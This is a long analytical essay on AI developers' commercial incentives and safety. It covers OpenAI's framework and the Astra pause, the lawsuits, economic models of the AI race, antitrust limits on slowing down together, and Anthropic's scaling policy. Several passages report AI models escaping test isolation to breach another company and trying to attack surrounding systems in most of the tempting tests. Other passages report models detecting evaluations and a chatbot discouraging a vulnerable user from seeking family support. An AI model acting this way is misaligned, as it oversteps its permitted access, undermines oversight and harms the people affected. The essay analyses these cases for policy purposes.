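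*Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes Hill as saying that the safer chatbot led to "less usage". But the investigation gives no return rates for GPT-5, so the size of the drop is unknown. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides safety, so some users may have disliked it for other reasons.

Even a small loss of revenue could outweigh the legal risk. Suppose a chatbot earns $10 billion a year and a warmer personality would add 1%, or $100 million. If the warmer version led to 20 lawsuits a year costing $3 million each, the company would be $40 million better off. It would choose the colder version only if it expected to pay much larger damages, cared about the users for their own sake, or feared for its reputation or its freedom to operate.

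### A promise that depends on rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework ten days before the GPT-4o update. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning an event that kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy at least $100 billion or so, so flattery was outside its scope. The framework tracks whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or improving AI itself.

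A model reaches the "High" level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the "Critical" level if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and a Critical model needs them even during development.

The revised version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

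Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier position that it would release nothing above "medium risk", and the clause about rivals drew criticism. The two positions differ less than they appear to, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a very capable model with very good safeguards could in principle have passed under either version. The clause about rivals did loosen the policy, however.

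The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is weak on its own. If OpenAI blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still comply. Most of the protection has to come from the condition about overall risk, and whether OpenAI meets that condition depends on how readily attackers switch between models.

Suppose 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack and each asks once. Most use a rival's model because it is easier, but 200 stay with ChatGPT because they already have an account. OpenAI blocks 95% of those 200 requests, so 10 get through. If it blocked 41%, 118 would get through. So a rival's carelessness doesn't by itself make OpenAI's safeguards useless. To judge how much they still help, OpenAI would need to know where attackers go, and it would be making that judgment while losing business to the rival.

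One advantage of a conditional promise over an unconditional one is that a rival gains less from cutting safety if it expects OpenAI to follow, as in the two-firm example. But this deters the rival only if OpenAI's matching cuts would lose it customers, and a developer that gives its model away may not care about losing them.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, since doing so would have required a public announcement. In May 2026 it wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, leaving the older Preparedness Framework in force for the company's own decisions. In August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it had apparently not published a new version by early December.

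### Paying for Astra in compute and delay

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the systems meant to isolate them during hacking tests and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

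A different unreleased model, Astra, then did so well on hacking tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this on 7 August, the day after the company reached that conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI had told the government voluntarily.

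OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is unusually specific about the delays the company accepted. It paused one important stage of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and introduced monitoring that checks a model's internal activity as it works and can alert staff to suspicious behaviour. Staff are meant to stop the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

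Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", but the figure doesn't apply to everything OpenAI runs. If monitored work used 30% of the company's computing power, monitoring would add 6% to the company's total.

The figure happens to match the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023, and this time the company seems to be providing it. One likely reason is that the earlier team's research was separate from the products, so managers could refuse it chips without delaying the products. OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models with tools, so managers can't do the training run without it.

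By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

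The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It may have thought that those controls met the requirement, or that the requirement did not yet apply because it had not confirmed Astra's level. OpenAI chose when to confirm the level, and did so in the same announcement in which it declared the safeguards sufficient.

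The safety measures also inconvenienced customers. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI saw sales of AI for defending against hackers as a critical source of revenue, so it was restricting something it badly wanted to sell. But selling protection from hackers also gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to stop its own models from hacking people.

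### Losses and flat revenue

OpenAI made these choices while losing a lot of money. In the third quarter of 2026 it reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its costs were therefore about $21 billion, or $230 million a day. According to The Wall Street Journal, its annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

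Two weeks of spending at that rate comes to about $3.2 billion, but the training pause cost far less because ChatGPT kept running and most employees kept working. A better estimate would start from the revenue the delay postponed. If a new model would add $5 billion a year to revenue, each week of delay would cost about $100 million. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a competitor during the delay and never came back. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue that lost 1% of it this way would lose $500 million every year.

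OpenAI paid for safety in August despite losing money. It can afford monitoring or a short pause as long as investors keep covering its losses, but those investors expect growth in return. Two months of flat revenue would be ordinary for a mature firm, but OpenAI has to explain them because it loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in. The pressure to win back users is therefore probably greater now than it was during the Code Orange of 2025. The Astra pause came before revenue levelled off, so it can't show how OpenAI behaves under that pressure.

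### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died on 11 April. The chatbot sometimes suggested calling a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died two weeks before the HH update, so the version OpenAI withdrew cannot have caused his death. His parents sued in August. By November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and a year later it faced more than a dozen private suits over various alleged harms.

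State governments followed, with Florida suing in June 2026 and eight other states on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on common policies. No court has yet decided these claims.

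OpenAI may pay several years later for choices it made in 2025, but this delay is much shorter than DuPont's. At a 10% discount rate, $1 billion paid in 2029 is worth $683 million in 2025, while DuPont could value a payment 33 years away at about a twentieth of its face value. The victims' families also had a written record of the conversations, which DuPont's neighbours had no equivalent of.

The private suits are small compared with OpenAI's spending. If 15 of them cost $20 million each, the $300 million total would equal OpenAI's costs for about a day and a third in the third quarter. The states are a bigger threat, because they can seek penalties on behalf of many users and ask a court to order changes to ChatGPT.

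### Liability, reputation or regulation?

The dates help to show which of these pressures moved OpenAI.

| Date | Pressure | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | Users ridicule the GPT-4o update | Partial fix on 27 April, rollback from 28 April |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue | Parental controls on 29 September |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Two-week training pause and wider monitoring by 18 August |
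| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue | New protections for teenagers on 30 October |

Of the pressures on OpenAI, the threat to its reputation prompted the quickest response. When the company withdrew the GPT-4o update, nobody had sued over it and no regulator had intervened. But ridicule led OpenAI to address only the fault that people could see, and its other faults drew attention only after reports of deaths and delusions.

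The Raine lawsuit cannot explain GPT-5, which came out earlier the same month. Altman had received strange emails from users in March, and in June the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told employees what his team was doing to protect vulnerable people. Employees told him how much the work mattered to them, some because of difficult experiences in their own families. Concern for users, fear of bad publicity and fear of future lawsuits could all have motivated the work.

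The lawsuit more plausibly explains the parental controls, which OpenAI introduced about five weeks later, after running ChatGPT for nearly three years without them. OpenAI also began searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and alerting parents if a child seemed to be planning either. In January 2026 it started using software to estimate users' ages so that it could give teenagers a more restricted version. These measures limit what some customers can do, and parents who don't like what they find may close the account.

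Regulators were pressing OpenAI at the same time. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to it about the safety of young users. OpenAI needed their cooperation to adopt its for-profit structure, which it did in October after agreeing to safety conditions. They had more influence than a fine would have given them because they could delay a restructuring worth billions to OpenAI's investors. We can't separate their effect from that of the lawsuit, which also drew public attention to the case.

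OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists protections for teenagers dated 30 October 2026, 16 days after the eight states sued. OpenAI could hardly have designed and built them from scratch in that time, but it might have hurried to finish them. Florida's suit had also given it four months' warning.

OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident under its own policy. No law required it to, but the government had shown in June, by forcing Anthropic to suspend two models, that it might step in if a developer did not. The incident had also harmed another company, which could have sued. These pressures all favored a pause, and OpenAI's engineers had just watched a model do something they had not expected.

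OpenAI has since asked for limits that would bind its competitors too. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI companies may have to slow down as AI does more of the research and becomes harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for companies to act together on the pace of development and for governments to change their incentives. A company that wanted to slow down but feared losing customers would ask for this, but so would one whose revenue had stopped growing and whose rivals were pulling ahead. OpenAI gives up very little by asking until a government agrees, so we can't tell from the request how long it would wait if its competitors kept going.

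## Models of the AI race: what one developer's restraint achieves

No leading AI developer has stopped for long while its rivals carried on, so nobody has observed what one developer would achieve by slowing down alone. Economists have instead built models of a race between profit-seeking developers. In the most detailed one, a developer that slows down alone achieves a little over a quarter of what a rule binding all developers would. Many of that model's inputs are assumptions. Other models show when one developer's restraint might spread to its rivals.

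### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early formal account of the problem. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will do no harm if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

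If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Say it leads the runner-up by d. The runner-up could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Counting a safe win as 1 and a disaster as 0, that would be worth s − d to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e measures how much a team minds losing. The runner-up gives up only if losing is worth at least as much as overtaking, which means that

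**s ≤ d / e**

A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival that cares only about winning (e = 1) can therefore choose a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the rival minds losing half as much, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The paper also finds that extra teams can add to the danger and that it grows when teams know more about each other's skill.

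Three years later, Askell and colleagues described the race as a collective action problem like the two-firm game. Neither paper estimates how much safer a slower race would be.

### Why a racing developer won't wait a month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) attempts such an estimate for three developers. Each divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research (work that makes models more powerful). The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, while safety research stays at 5%.

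A slower race gives safety research more time before each new level of capability arrives. A catastrophe caused by any developer's AI would destroy the value of all three. Each developer tries to maximise

**e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)**

- H is the industry's cumulative hazard, the monthly risks of catastrophe added up. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−H).
- T is the number of months the developer takes to finish, and r is its monthly discount rate.
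- Π is the prize, the value of commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning it.
- B is what the developer is worth without the prize.

N is the number of developers, and κ measures how much speed matters. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets r at 0.25% and κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

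Suppose B is $100 billion and Π is $300 billion, which fits Gan's assumption that the prize makes up half of the industry's value. With equal chances of winning, each developer is worth $200 billion if it survives. Finishing a month earlier than planned raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion. Getting its money a month sooner adds $0.5 billion, for a total of $5.5 billion. The $5 billion is Δw × V in the decision rule, the value of the market that a firm expects to lose by waiting.

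The benefit of waiting is smaller because one developer controls only a third of the danger. If a month's delay by all three developers would cut cumulative hazard by 0.01, a month's delay by one would cut it by a third of that, which protects a third of 1% of the developer's $200 billion, or about $0.67 billion. To make up for the $5.5 billion loss, a month's delay by all three would have to cut cumulative hazard by about 0.083.

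With N developers, the gain from saving a month is r + κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is now the prize's share of the industry's value, Π/(Π + NB). Each developer counts only one Nth of the hazard, so the threshold in a race is N times this gain. A common rule moves all the developers together, so nobody's odds of winning the prize change. The industry also counts the whole hazard, so the threshold under a common rule is just r.

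| Situation | Smallest cut in hazard that justifies a month's delay | With three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | r | 0.25% |
| Race in which speed doesn't affect who wins | Nr | 0.75% |
| Race for the prize | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% |

A racing developer therefore refuses delays up to 33 times as valuable as the least valuable delay the industry would accept as a group.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

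| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three race, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
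| Four or five race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule comes close to banning capability research. The developers still finish in under six years because Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Over 69 months it grows almost 2,900-fold, so even 0.06% of it ends up being more than all the computing power they started with.

With the dollar figures above, and after allowing for the risk of catastrophe and the wait, the common rule would raise each developer's value from about $48 billion in the race to about $159 billion. The developers race anyway, for the same reason as in the two-firm game.

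In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe would be 33% if each developer counted all the hazard that its own research adds but still competed for the prize. It would be 12% if the contest disappeared and each developer still counted only a third of that hazard. This supports the earlier argument that making firms pay for harm can leave in place their largest reason for refusing a delay. But the contest raises the risk so much partly because each developer ignores two-thirds of the hazard, so each problem makes the other worse.

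The contest would also end if every developer immediately published its discoveries about capability, because nobody could then get ahead. In Gan's model, developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, they would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read what they published. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, so it leaves out the help that publication would give to hackers or terrorists.

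### When one developer slows down

The next table shows what happens if one developer limits its capability research and the other two respond in their own interest. The last column gives the results of Gan's formula for the dollar figures above.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share | Probability of catastrophe | If all three had the same limit | Restrained developer's expected value |
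|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | $48 billion |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | $47 billion |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | $46 billion |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | $38 billion |

One developer's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every developer. Even so, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57% would be an enormous benefit to the world.

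Moderate restraint also costs the developer little. Cutting research from 50% to 5% lowers the risk by ten percentage points and reduces the developer's expected value by about 4%, because its better chance of survival makes up for most of what it loses in the race. An owner who cared even slightly about other people might accept that loss. The rivals gain much more. If one developer nearly stops, each of the other two is worth about $100 billion, more than double its value when all three race.

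Restraint would cost a developer more if falling behind also damaged the rest of its business. In Gan's formula, a developer that finishes four years after its rivals still keeps all of B, but its customers and best researchers might leave. Without B, the most restrained developer would be worth only about $1 billion.

One developer's restraint can make its rivals slow down or speed up. It makes each rival more likely to win, so each has more to lose from a catastrophe relative to what it would gain from another month. But it also makes the contest between the rivals closer, so each month counts for more. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B, and speed up if it is less. With three developers, the threshold is three times B, which equals the prize Gan assumes, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals. A larger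 one makes them slow down.

### More safety research at the same speed

Governments could require every developer to do more safety research without regulating speed. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Developers put all their remaining computing power into capability research, which rises from 50% to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower the probability of catastrophe to 4%.

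Better safety research has a similar side effect. If each month of research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But a month's delay would then be worth less, so developers would speed up, which would cancel about a quarter of the benefit and leave the risk at 66%.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then sets κ so that this is their best choice. The 8.3% is therefore what the contest must produce to explain the assumed half share, and is not evidence that developers are racing that hard.

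If the probability of catastrophe in the race is 25%, the threshold falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month and a common rule lowers the risk to 4%. The share of the difference that the contest explains then depends on which cause Gan removes first, but it averages less than half. If the probability is below about 12%, no value of κ makes half of computing power the best choice, because impatience and the shared hazard are enough to push developers above half. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, though these estimates are not specifically for a race this fast.

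The value of waiting depends above all on how quickly safety research progresses. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If extra time brought no new safety knowledge, even a common rule would not slow the developers down, because waiting would only expose them to dangerous models for longer. Anyone who doubts that a pause would produce useful safety research therefore has reason to doubt the 69-month figure too.

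### The missing revenue

Gan does not model the revenue developers earn from customers, although customers receive 45% of the computing power. This omission could overstate or understate the cost of restraint. A developer that cut capability research to 10% of its computing power could give customers 85% instead of 45%. If it had $50 billion in annual revenue and could sell the extra capacity at the same price, its revenue would rise to about $94 billion. But its next models would arrive later, and customers might switch to a rival's newer model.

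The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one developer and its customers but leaves out rivals. A regulator limits both how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. The developer can take computing power for extra safety research from customers or from capability research.

Taking computing power from capability research delays new models, while taking it from customers does not. It also delays the day when customers can use the computing power that this research no longer needs. If customers would have more than about 64% of the total after that day, the developer loses less by taking computing power only from them now. If they would have less, the developer should take some from capability research too.

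Giving up 11.5% of the services that customers would receive during the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous case. The developer does best by spending more of the safety budget early, because knowledge gained early makes every later stage safer.

This suggests that a developer could make its work much safer without slowing its research, provided its customers accept slower or scarcer service. But the paper measures the value of services to customers, not the developer's revenue, and represents the threat from rivals only as a 12-month deadline, so it cannot show how many customers would leave for a competitor that served them better. No model described here includes both the race and the developer's revenue, which leaves a serious gap in estimating what restraint costs a developer that depends on sales.

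### When racing stops

Developers in Gan's race choose a pace once and cannot react when a rival changes course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's advances.

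For example, a year of top-speed progress might raise a firm's own profits by about 20% and lower its rival's by about 10%, while safety advances half as fast. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year (20% minus 10%). If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5%. The model's two thresholds are therefore the 5% a year that each firm gains when both race, and the 10% that a firm gives up if it slows down alone.

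| Risk of disaster from racing | General condition | In the example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Under 5% a year | Firms race |
| Medium | Between the thresholds | 5% to 10% | Either racing or restraint can last |
| High | Above (1 − g)α | Over 10% | Restraint can last, endless racing cannot |

In the middle range, both firms prefer mutual restraint, but neither wants to slow down for a rival that will keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader slows down, lets its rival catch up and then finds that the rival won't stop. The leader ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival does stop, both firms stay safe. With stakes like these, the leader risks little by trying restraint first, and what the firms expect of each other matters more than their profits.

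Restraint is harder if it starts late. When safety research is already far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing because waiting for the research to catch up would take too long. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but in this model it is never enough on its own to rule out a race.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm can speed up in private and reveal its new model only when it is ready to sell. In the example above, a firm that hides its progress for six months gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if rivals discover a speed-up soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could let outside evaluators track their internal research.

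*Racing to the Precipice* reached the opposite conclusion about information because its teams choose only once. A team that knows the race is close has reason to cut safety, and nobody can respond afterwards. Developers release new models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. But outside evaluators would still need to reveal a secret sprint early enough for rivals to respond.

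### More money and more developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work at least as well as people. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they shift resources toward speed when there are more competitors. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

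A firm might take part in such a race because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part. Suppose that winning safely is worth $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost every firm $100 billion, and the chance of a catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. Even the winner can expect to lose $20 billion. But if the others continue, a firm that drops out expects to lose $60 billion, whereas one of three equal firms still in the race expects to lose about $47 billion because it has a one-in-three chance of winning.

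Giving each firm more money always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. The effect reverses at the same critical number of firms. More resources can improve safety when there are few firms, according to an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work. A rich developer may therefore use extra revenue to become safer if it has one rival, but uses it to go faster if it has ten.

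The Harris School of Public Policy also reports a more hopeful result for a firm acting alone. If the firm can convince its rivals that it will stay cautious, they should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough or the restraint severe enough. A press release isn't enough in either model, because the firm has to make a commitment that it can't easily withdraw.

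### Why competition can also make AI safer

Tsoy's model of travel agencies with chatbots gives the opposite answer about competition, and the formula for the agencies' profits shows why.

In a hypothetical example, two agencies sell similar services and each earns a profit of 100. (On Tsoy's scales, costs are 0.4 and the similarity of the services is 0.8.) Safety training would cost an agency 15 and cut its other costs by 10%, partly by preventing accidents. If only one agency pays for the training, its profit rises to 108 (123 before paying for the training) and its rival's falls to 91. If both pay, each earns 99 (114 before paying).

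| | B trains its chatbot | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains its chatbot** | 99, 99 | 108, 91 |
| **A does not** | 91, 108 | 100, 100 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which each agency does better by paying whether or not the other pays. Both therefore pay, which makes chatbots safer but leaves both agencies slightly worse off than if neither had paid.

An agency that prevents a mistake keeps the savings, and competition adds to that reward by bringing it customers. But competition discourages a developer from making a global catastrophe less likely, because the developer would give up part of its lead while every rival shared the benefit.

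Real developers face both situations at once, so competition could increase a company's total safety budget even as the risk of catastrophe rises. Outsiders would learn more from what a developer spends on each kind of risk than from the total.

Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, whether they apply to the supplier of the model or to the firms that use it. But strict standards reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

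### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and to have an internal team make sure that its internal controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further checks.

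The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. It might lead developers to do more safety research, but in Gan's model the risk is still 54% even if all of them raise their safety share to 25%. The Accord's text mentions that it could be written into law. This would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own pace.

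Gan's model may underrate the auditors, because its developers never learn anything about each other during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators who could reveal a rival's hidden progress would make mutual restraint easier to sustain. The Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so for now it does little to support restraint in this way. A government could change that at low cost by requiring auditors to report sudden jumps in capability.

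Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so auditors may also miss dangerous abilities before release.

### Why developers can't simply agree to wait

A private agreement to slow down might break American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors because companies can use them to raise prices or avoid improving their products. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists concerns that AI developers might raise by working together, including limits on output, division of markets and the exchange of sensitive information. A promise to delay new models could look like a limit on output, whatever the reason for it.

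Courts treat qualifying joint research and standard-setting more leniently under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, weighing the benefits against any harm to competition. Testing each other's models for dangers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, probably fits this approach well, but an agreement not to do research fits it less well.

Uncertainty about the law may discourage even lawful cooperation on safety. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can be enough to deter developers. In 2024, Anthropic asked the government for guidance on what developers could do together. The government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, applied only until 2024.

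In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that a lawsuit filed that month accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. Publicly supporting the same policy does not prove that they made an agreement, but the suit could make executives reluctant to discuss how long each company would wait.

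AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration's view is that established companies want to keep newcomers out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Lawyers and economists have not settled whether a joint slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection, a question that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to contributors in November.

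The terms of an agreement are easier to judge than the companies' motives. A limit on training more powerful models, which ends once those models pass agreed safety tests, is easier to defend than one that also covers prices or stops new companies from catching up. Gan similarly distinguishes limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

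A law that limited how fast developers could advance would avoid most of this problem, because a company that obeys the law has not made a deal with its rivals. Companies can generally lobby for such a law together without breaking antitrust rules. But it would bind only developers in the government's jurisdiction, and each of them would still gain by advancing in secret.

Any limit on speed therefore needs someone to check each developer's research. If developers checked each other, they would be exchanging the kind of information that worries antitrust lawyers. A government agency or an independent evaluator could instead inspect every company and tell the others only whether it had kept to the limit.

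## Anthropic: safety costs that rivals did not share

Without a law or an agreement, a developer that wants to slow down has to do it alone. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has written about this problem at length. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes its aim as showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, which spared it a possible cost, and told investors that profit was only one of its duties. That year it also took on costs that its rivals did not share, losing government business because it would not lift its limits on military use and delaying the training of its next model.

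### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause developing or releasing a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place first, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave its reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it was likely enough to prepare for.

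This implies that a lone pause could make the world less safe, which is a stronger claim than that it would achieve little. Gan's model supports only the weaker claim, because one developer's restraint still lowers the risk in that model. A pause would raise the risk only if the company that stopped was doing safety work that nobody else would do, and needed the newest models for it. Both could be true of Anthropic, but it sells those models and so has an obvious interest in believing this.

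Anthropic also gave a more commercial explanation. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, objected that Anthropic had replaced firm limits with arguments that only Anthropic has to find reasonable. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also credits the company with breaking its commitment openly instead of quietly ignoring it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The Next Web was harsher about the timing, pointing out that Anthropic weakened its pledge, withheld its most powerful model on safety grounds, and then released a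 version of that model four days before filing to list its shares.

The old promise had never forced a pause, so dropping it saved Anthropic no money that month, but it did remove a possible future cost. If there was a one-in-five chance that the promise would one day force a pause costing $10 billion in lost business, dropping it was worth $2 billion to the company. Dropping it also shifted risk to the people whom such a pause would have protected.

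Anthropic was following OpenAI, which had added its own clause about less careful competitors ten months earlier. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after a rival acts, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise before any rival had forced it to.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year protect that model even against well-resourced attackers. This roughly matches "Security Level 4" on a scale from the think tank RAND. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and outside review of its risk reports, but it does not promise to reach that level.

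For highly capable models, an appendix adds some promises that depend on competitors. The last row of the table follows from what the other two rows leave out.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protection, and delay until it does |
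| A close rival cannot make that argument, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The first promise resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The second is a sensible strategy in the two-firm game if the firms meet repeatedly, because it rewards a careful rival. But Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In a race that close, one careless or secretive competitor is enough to put Anthropic in the bottom row.

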